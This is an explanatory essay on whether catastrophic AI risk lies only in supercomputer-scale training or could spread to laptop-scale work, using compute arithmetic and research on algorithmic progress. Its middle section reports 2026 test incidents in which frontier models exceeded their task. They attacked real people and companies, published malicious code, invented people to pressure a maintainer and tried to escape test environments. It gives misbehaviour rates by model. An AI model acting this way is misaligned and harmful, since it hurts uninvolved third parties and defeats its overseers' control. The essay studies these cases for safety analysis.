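# AI risk at laptop scale and at supercomputer scale, and where precautions should be concentrated

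## What do laptop scale and supercomputer scale mean?

In machine learning, programs acquire abilities from data instead of from hand-written rules. Most people who practise it use modest equipment, such as a laptop, a graphics card sold for video games, or a few hours on a university server. A few companies use whole data centres and devote months of machine time to a single system. Many people who fear serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), up to humans losing control of it, think the danger lies in these few large projects and that ordinary machine learning needs no special care. Some laws reflect a similar idea and impose duties only above a certain amount of computation.

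Much of the position's appeal is that it would leave nearly everyone alone. It is harder to test than it looks, because what a laptop can do depends on the task. Someone can use a computer to train a model from scratch, modify an existing model, run one, or do research that changes what other people can build. A laptop is far too weak for some of these tasks but adequate for others.

### What a model is, and how to count the work

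A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The program handles text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. To train the model, the developer has the program predict a passage, measures the error, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across all the training data. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference, and it doesn't change the parameters.

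Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are trained in two stages, which Kaplan (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The first, pretraining on text, produces a raw model that is good at compressing, or in effect predicting, what people write. The second, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

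"Compute" is the field's word for the arithmetic all this takes. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations that go into training a model. People often confuse this total with speed, partly because chip makers advertise FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler convert between the two using an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip. At its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (a 19 with nineteen zeros after it) in a week.

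Rated speeds are peaks that real training rarely approaches. In practice, such a chip sustains roughly 10^14 FLOP per second, about a third of the A100's rating. A top consumer graphics card sustains about the same, and a good laptop perhaps a tenth as much. At 10^14 FLOP per second, one chip performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. It would need over 300,000 years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which is about the highest estimate for any model now on sale.

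Nobody waits that long, because chips and methods improve so fast that a slow run is overtaken by one that starts later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months. Completing 10^27 FLOP in nine months takes more than 400,000 chips at the sustained rate above, or fewer if the chips are newer and faster. Such a run is at supercomputer scale, which means it uses thousands of specialised chips or more, wired together in a data centre. Laptop scale means work that fits on one personal computer or one consumer graphics card. Much of machine learning falls between the two and runs on university clusters and rented servers.

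### Two formulas

For language models a simple rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the program makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, which brings the total to 6. Inference needs only the prediction, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

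Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has roughly 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. The rule gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take the single chip over 200 years. For Llama 3 70B, the same calculation gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly consistent with Epoch AI's description of that model as just under 10^25.

Memory follows a different rule:

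memory ≈ parameters × bits per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits (2 bytes), so the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, using fewer bits. At 4 bits, the model shrinks to about 4 GB, usually with a modest loss of quality, and can run on an ordinary laptop with some memory left for the text it is processing. A model that would have taken one chip two centuries to train then takes up less space than many video games. The gap between what is needed to train a model and what is needed to run it can get so wide because the number of training tokens affects the first formula but not the second.

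Many of today's larger models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes any given token. For these models, the compute rule uses only the active parameters, while the memory rule still uses all of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for instance, has 235 billion parameters with 22 billion active, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by 6 and by 22 billion gives about 36 trillion tokens, which is the amount Alibaba reports. (Using all 235 billion would give about a tenth of that.) Such a model takes little compute to train for its size but a lot of memory to store, nearly 120 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

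### Where the landmarks lie

Figures for the leading models are much less certain than this arithmetic, because the companies mostly keep them private. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI warns that this estimate relies on public statements from xAI that are often vague. It labels the figure "Speculative", which it defines as accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction. That gives a range from below 2 × 10^25 to above 10^28 FLOP.

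Even less information is available for 2026. Epoch AI's table of capable models gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, estimates nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than fifty million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018.

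Anthropic's models seem to need less compute. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The statement covers some models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there rightly points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more.

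A leading model of 2026 therefore probably took between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP to train, and some very good ones took less. The uncertainty doesn't affect whether the work is supercomputer scale, since even 10^25 FLOP would take one chip 3,000 years, but it greatly affects which models exceed a legal threshold.

| Reference point | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one chip at 10^14 FLOP per second | Basis |
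|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2 days | Bhatia |
| One laptop for a month | about 3 × 10^19 | 3 days | assumes 10^13 FLOP per second |
| Student project | about 6 × 10^19 | 1 week | assumes one data-centre chip for a week |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10^21 | 1.6 years | Bhatia |
| Small model: 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7 × 10^23 | 230 years | the formula above |
| Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1,800 years | Epoch AI, within a factor of 10 |
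| Line in the EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3,200 years | Heim and Koessler |
| Line in US Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) | 10^26 | 32,000 years | Heim and Koessler |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 years | Epoch AI, within a factor of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | about 300,000 years | Bhatia |

The bottom of the table will soon be out of date. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also counts any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as "large-scale". The 8-billion-parameter model used several times that much training compute, yet it runs on a laptop.

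### Four uses of one computer

For training from scratch, a laptop is about as weak as the table suggests. A month of laptop compute is enough to train GPT-1, which produced a nonsensical telephone conversation when Bhatia prompted it with "Albert Einstein is known for". Today's better methods would get more out of the same month, but training GPT-6 Astra took thirty million times as much compute.

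Modifying a model takes much less compute than training one from scratch. It starts from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so the original training is already done. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of data. By the formula, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, say ten thousand examples of a page or two each, takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of what the original training took. That would take 80 minutes on the single chip or a night on the laptop.

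Memory is the tighter limit here, because ordinary fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for every parameter and would need well over 100 GB. People avoid this by freezing the original parameters in quantised form and training a small set of added ones, often under 1 per cent of the total.

Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning by a large developer usually takes around 1 per cent of pretraining compute. The largest case they knew of took up to about 14 per cent, leaving aside one small robotics model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 1 per cent is already more than two years on the chip. Their figures are from 2024, and reinforcement learning has grown a good deal since then. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise ability by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so a small amount of compute at this stage can change ability a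 lot.

Distillation falls somewhere between training and modifying a model. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model gains abilities that would have taken more compute to learn from raw text. The smaller model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one, so the figure is a little misleading as a measure of the total compute behind the smaller model.

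Whether a computer can run a model depends first on whether the model fits in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of 30 to 40 billion parameters needs 15 to 20 GB, which a single high-end consumer graphics card can hold. Here, "small model" means any model up to about that size. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, needs about 500 GB. No laptop has that much memory, but a single well-equipped server does.

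To produce each token, a computer must read all the active parameters from memory. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can therefore write about 25 tokens a second with the 4 GB model, which is faster than most people read. But it cannot serve a million users or keep thousands of copies working together. Running a model on that scale takes a data centre, just as training does. Models that fit on consumer hardware are also weaker than the frontier models of the same date, though the gap shrinks over time.

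Research is the hardest of the four to place because its product is often an idea. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms, like data and trained models, are easy to share and therefore hard to control, whereas chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Their best example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as others already had. Training the larger version took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, according to the 2017 paper that introduced it, which is slightly less than the laptop-month in the table. Most of the people who later used a million times as much compute on models of this design worked at other organizations.

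That number makes the laptop look somewhat more capable than it is, because it covers only the final training run and leaves out the failed attempts that came before. Figures for frontier models can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than its predecessor GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

Many ideas also show their worth only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in which the mixture-of-experts design might save about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and three-quarters in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A student who tested such a method on one machine would see a slight improvement and could easily publish it without knowing how much it would help a company with a data centre.

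## Why might the danger lie in the largest projects?

Only a company with a data centre can find out what a method does in a run of 10^26 FLOP. People who want strict precautions for the largest projects, and none for ordinary machine learning, start from that fact. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's capability grows with its training compute.
2. The largest training runs therefore produce abilities that nobody has tested.
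3. Only a highly capable system could escape human control.
4. Few organisations can afford such runs.
5. So if those few organisations take care, they deal with most of the risk, at little cost to everyone else.

The first four steps are mostly sound. The fifth follows from them only if we also assume that a danger which first appears in the largest projects will stay there.

### Who makes the argument

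The best-known public statement of this view is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories feared a race towards ever-larger models whose behaviour their makers could not predict, but added that "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) limited the request to "frontier runs by the largest of AI development efforts". To define "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute suggested a limit on training compute, because most researchers considered compute a good proxy for a model's power.

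A year later Sastry and colleagues defended the exemption for everyone else at more length. They would leave consumer hardware out of compute rules altogether, partly to protect privacy. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. "No individual consumer, or even university lab or start-up", they wrote, would reach the 10^26 FLOP named in the US executive order of 2023, because renting that much compute cost at least $100 million. (They were being generous. Their footnote works out the price of GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and at the same prices 10^26 comes to over $500 million.)

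More recent advocates tend to define their target by what a system can do. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which now has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to "pacing" frontier development. Anthropic's support carries some weight because the company would have to slow down too under such a scheme, although so would its competitors. As things stand, neither proposal would affect ordinary machine learning.

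Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, also argue that the decisions of the largest investors in compute deserve particular scrutiny. Unlike the open letters, the paper offers a model of why new dangers should appear first in those investors' projects.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The model has two steps. Money buys operations, and it buys more of them as chips improve. Operations buy performance, and they buy more of it as methods improve. In the longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write this as

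performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. "Performance" means a hard measurement such as the error rate on a test. "Capability" means what the model can do in the world, and it can jump while performance climbs smoothly.

As both functions rise over time, any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). For instance, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The rise also means that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance (the performance effect).

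A hypothetical example shows how the two combine. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on a training run, a company spends $10 million and a hobbyist spends $10,000, and the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls tenfold every two years. That rate is close to what Pilz and colleagues report for image recognition, where better methods halved the compute required every nine months and chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years. At the start, a dangerous ability, X, would cost $10 billion to reach.

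| Year | Cost of training a model with X | Who can afford it | What the laboratory's $1 billion buys, at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | nobody | $1 billion of training |
| 2 | $1 billion | the laboratory | $10 billion |
| 6 | $10 million | the company too | $1 trillion |
| 12 | $10,000 | the hobbyist too | $1,000 trillion |

The laboratory gets X first and is the only one of the three to have it for four years. The hobbyist gets X ten years after the laboratory, which by then can still do the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training as the hobbyist. However dangerous X is, the delay depends only on the ratio between the budgets and the speed at which costs fall. In this example, each factor of ten in budget shortens the wait by two years.

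Real leads can be longer or shorter than this. Large investors lengthen their lead by raising their spending and keeping some of their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. The lead shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger one would now give its owner almost no advantage. The simple model also assumes that people can only use models they have trained themselves. As its authors acknowledge, a developer that publishes a model's parameters gives everyone its capabilities at once and can't take them back.

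The case for focusing on the largest projects depends on the claim that capability grows with training compute. The evidence for this is good among general-purpose models built with similar methods at about the same time. Researchers have measured regular improvements with compute, known as scaling laws, in language, protein structure and speech. The link is much looser across different methods and dates. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with much less compute than GPT-6 Astra used. Sastry and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations. The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that compute is a good measure of risk at all. The argument can still hold with a loose link as long as the most capable general-purpose models come from the few organisations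 with the most compute, as they do in 2026.

### What frontier models did during tests in 2026

In 2026 several of those models attacked real people and companies during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Testers use these exercises to measure hacking ability, and they switch off the filters that normally block such work.

Anthropic describes four such incidents. An outside company had built the exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its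 fictional target because the names were similar, then copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated parties' accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to find a way to abort its task.

Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, because they wrote this in their reasoning. But when its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now describes the behaviour more harshly, as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

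The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs, which involved seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

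UK AISI returned to the case in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the incident with every action simulated, editing the model's notes to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked directly, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. After sixteen edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

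These incidents support the claim that the largest runs produce things nobody has tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and looked partly real and partly simulated. However, the tests mainly missed the model's disposition to misbehave, since Anthropic already knew that it could hack.

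These incidents are weaker evidence about whether only highly capable systems could escape human control. Lack of ability clearly limited the damage. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number but failed to get it, and when it gave up an attack in the institute's simulations, the main reason it wrote down was a practical obstacle, such as a test meant to keep bots from opening accounts. A more capable model would have got further. But Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task, or of an attempt to evade oversight, in its four incidents. A system that set out to escape would need to obtain money and computers and keep them while people tried to shut it down. It's reasonable to think that this takes great ability, but no incident so far has tested it.

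### Did the larger models behave worse?

After the incidents, both Anthropic and the institute ran a range of models through simulated scenarios. These are the percentages of runs in which each model misbehaved:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider: Järviniemi and colleagues | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise: Anthropic | Tried to break out of its test environment: Anthropic |
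|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | 33 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |

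The first column offers some support for the view that danger rises with capability. The rate climbs across the three OpenAI models, as it does from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the same rise for the OpenAI models. (GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, which they were.)

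The pattern breaks down after Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code, though nobody suggests that it is a less capable model. Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's mid-sized line, had the highest rate in the test of breaking out, although the company's own caption lists Mythos 5 as the highest. The improvement may come from better training or from the newer Claude models' greater tendency to suspect that somebody is testing their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell the two explanations apart.

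A different experiment by Anthropic suggests that training can matter a great deal when model size is held fixed. The company trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating. It then put the variant and eight of its production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, through a simplified simulation of an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The variant attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the production models attacked in any run.

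Nobody ran these tests on a small model, so they can't show that small models are safe. Counting incidents in the world doesn't help either, because large laboratories look harder for them and disclose more. Anthropic found its first three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and later searched 481 million. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it urged other laboratories to do the same. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI has disclosed six more incidents and set up a new process for reporting problems internally. Mills's *Scoop* (2026) reports that the two companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. A person who runs an agent at home probably keeps few logs and has no one to search them. If such an agent had pestered a software maintainer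 in July, the maintainer might have been the only one to notice.

All of this harm came from running finished models, which is more awkward for the argument. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved a single copy of a model working for between 10 and 34 hours. Training those models took a data centre, but running one copy takes far less hardware. The institute hadn't trained any of the models it tested, and an outside company had built the exercises in which Anthropic's models went astray. Precautions that applied only to training would not have applied to either. The institute's remedies are tighter network controls and live monitoring, which anyone who runs a capable agent could adopt.

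Advocates of concentrating precautions can reply that the institute could run Mythos 5 without its filters only because Anthropic let it, so the developer still controlled who could do this. That control depends on the model's parameters staying on the developer's servers, so it would not extend to an equally capable model that anyone could download.

### From first at the top to everywhere

The strongest step in the argument is that few organisations can afford a frontier training run. But the cost only limits who can first train a model of a given ability. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 is much better than GPT-4, yet by Epoch AI's rough estimate it took less than a third of the training compute. A limit set in 2023 at GPT-4's training compute would not have covered it.

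Several proponents recognise this problem. Sastry and colleagues distinguish relative capability from absolute capability. Matching the frontier takes more and more compute, so rules about compute can continue to cover the leading projects. But the compute needed to match a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's, keeps falling, and will eventually be available on hardware that Sastry and colleagues would not regulate. They accept that risky abilities will increasingly become available on such "ungovernable" compute, and propose using the larger, governable machines in the meantime to build defences.

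Whether a lead in AI helps with defence depends on the danger. A laboratory with a long lead could find and repair software flaws before weaker models find them. In biology the lead may help little, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues make both points, and think governments may have to restrict the spread of some abilities altogether.

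The concentration argument is mainly about loss of control, which is also where it faces the most difficulty. To escape control, a system would need some absolute level of ability. It wouldn't need to be the best model of its day, though better models could help people to stop it. Suppose that the leading laboratory reaches that level, recognises that its new model would be uncontrollable and decides not to use it. As Pilz and colleagues point out, the means of building such a model would keep spreading, and the chance that somebody eventually builds one would keep growing. They add that leaders who put safety ahead of further progress could lose some of their advantage. On the invented numbers above, a laboratory that stopped at year 2 would have ten years before the hobbyist caught up and four before the company did. A rival with half the laboratory's budget would catch up in about seven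 months.

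## Could a dangerous system be trained on a single computer?

Not with the methods known in late 2026. Nobody knows how to train the equal of GPT-6 Astra on a machine at home. But no theorem or law of physics rules it out, and there are two serious reasons to think it could happen. The human brain seems to learn a great deal with modest computation, so an undiscovered method might let a gaming PC do the same. Even without such a discovery, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. (All this concerns training from scratch.)

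### How little hardware could be enough?

Nobody has proved a useful lower limit on the computing power needed to train a dangerous system. The arguments that work apply only to tiny machines. A Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, has 64 KB of memory, and a bare list of 10,000 English words takes up about 76 KB, so it's hard to see how any program on it could use language fluently. A Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, is probably safe too. Desktop computers matched it by the late 1990s, and millions of people have since had that much power without producing anything alarming. This is weak evidence, because for most of that time they didn't have today's methods.

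Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wouldn't be surprised if humans eventually fit general intelligence onto a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after a hundred or a thousand years. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who discusses the remark in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), knew of no written justification for it.

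The brain is better evidence because it is a working example. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each cell fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. He stresses that the science is far from settled, and scaling some models of the retina up to the whole brain gives figures as high as 10^20.

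These are speeds for running a brain-like system. For training, a natural comparison is the computation a person's brain does in the first thirty years of life, or about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the total is 10^24 FLOP, which is a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute but would still take one chip over 300 years. The time falls to about three years only at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. So the brain shows that far more efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show that one computer is enough.

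### An undiscovered method

Byrnes thinks one computer is probably enough. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that the human cortex is made of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar designs. The genome, which has to hold the instructions for building it, contains less than a gigabyte, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet that one design enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists, that nobody yet understands it, and that language models lack it and make up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He guesses that once somebody finds it, one consumer graphics card will be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.

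The numbers come mostly from his 2023 essay. He takes the lower part of Carlsmith's range, which assumes 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second and one FLOP for each. He then cuts the total by perhaps another factor of 100, reasoning that a programmer would write the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating nerve cells. (A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.) He also estimates that a brain stores no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12 GB, which would fit on the card.

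With that factor of 100, thirty years of learning takes 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, which the card could do in between twelve days and four months, but without it the same learning takes between three and thirty years. Byrnes says that he offers no justification for the factor. He gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC of 2023 could run a human-level system, but that is a separate and easier question than whether it could train one.

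Another objection is that evolution did much of the brain's training, so counting a single lifetime leaves out most of the computation needed. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned the design, but thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. Byrnes may be right about how short a description the design needs, but that is little evidence of how long people will take to discover it, and decades of well-funded work haven't done so yet.

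Byrnes explains why nobody has found such a method, if one exists, by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. The delay fits his point that an important idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but AI's role in the proof fits less well with his expectation that language models will be merely useful tools in the search, like search engines.

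In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* on the Alignment Forum, a critic argues that any new method would probably become powerful first on a large cluster. The critic expects somebody with far more hardware to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. Byrnes disagrees because he expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. A university group could do that much work before a large company noticed. If the work takes thousands of person-years, as it has with language models, the large projects will probably reach superintelligence first.

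### How fast is training getting cheaper?

The second route needs no breakthrough. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3- to 60-fold every year. Barnett, who works at MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development, warns that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. His broad definition of such a model includes those that could cause a catastrophe directly and those that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor.

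The gap between 3 and 60 comes largely from how researchers measure the rate. The more intuitive method is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with record-low training compute, and fit a line to their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. Scher (2025) used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* for models released between 2023 and 2025, with scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median across score levels was 16 times a year, and an average with subjective weights was 57, which he rounds to 60.

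One score level raises that average a great deal, because the compute needed to reach it appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. This is partly because the first model to reach it, xAI's Grok 3, used an unusually large amount. Without that level, the average is about 25-fold a year, using the same weights. The trend for GPT-4's level, one of the longest and best supported, is just under 9-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

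The other method is to fit an equation relating compute, release date and performance across many models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this for 2012 to 2023 and produced the figure of 3. That figure covers only pretraining, whereas Scher's scores also reflect gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Anson Ho, who worked on that estimate, reviews the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and accepts a critic's argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

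Other differences push the newer estimates up. Recent models often reason at length before they answer, which raises their scores but uses inference compute that the training figure leaves out. Developers also tune models to popular benchmarks. Ho's best guess for all stages of training together is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though he says his guess might change from day to day.

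### Extrapolating to one chip

The gap between a year's work on one chip, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and a run of 10^27 FLOP is a factor of about 330,000. If the required compute falls by the same factor every year, the wait is

years = log(330,000) / log(yearly factor)

The table shows how long it would take before one chip could do the training in a year.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Starting from 10^27 FLOP | The same, if chips also double in speed every two years | Starting from 10^26 FLOP |
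|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18.3 years | 12.2 years | 15.0 years |
| 3 times | 11.6 years | 8.8 years | 9.5 years |
| 10 times | 5.5 years | 4.8 years | 4.5 years |
| 60 times | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 2.5 years |

According to the second column, a home computer could train a model equal to GPT-6 Astra in 2038 at a rate of 3 times a year, in 2032 at 10 times, or in 2030 at 60 times. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, expected home training of dangerous models in "a decade or two", which is closest to the dates for the slower rates.

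GPT-6 Astra is only a stand-in for a dangerous system. If a dangerous system takes ten times as much compute to train, the wait grows by about two years at the slowest of those three rates and seven months at the fastest. The wait is shorter if a weaker model would already be dangerous.

The fastest rate is inconsistent with what has happened since GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and came out in March 2023. If the requirement had fallen 60-fold every year since then, a laptop could now train a model as good as GPT-4 in under a week, and nobody has reported anything close to that. At the 9-fold yearly rate that Scher's data give for GPT-4's level, it would take one chip about two years. That is much more plausible, but I would still want to see somebody do it before trusting the extrapolation.

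### Why a small run may gain less

The extrapolation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed or replaced a small Transformer's modern components one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most components saved less than half the compute. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total stayed below 100 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023.

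They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. If the trend holds up to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an early Transformer is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from new methods than developers with small budgets.

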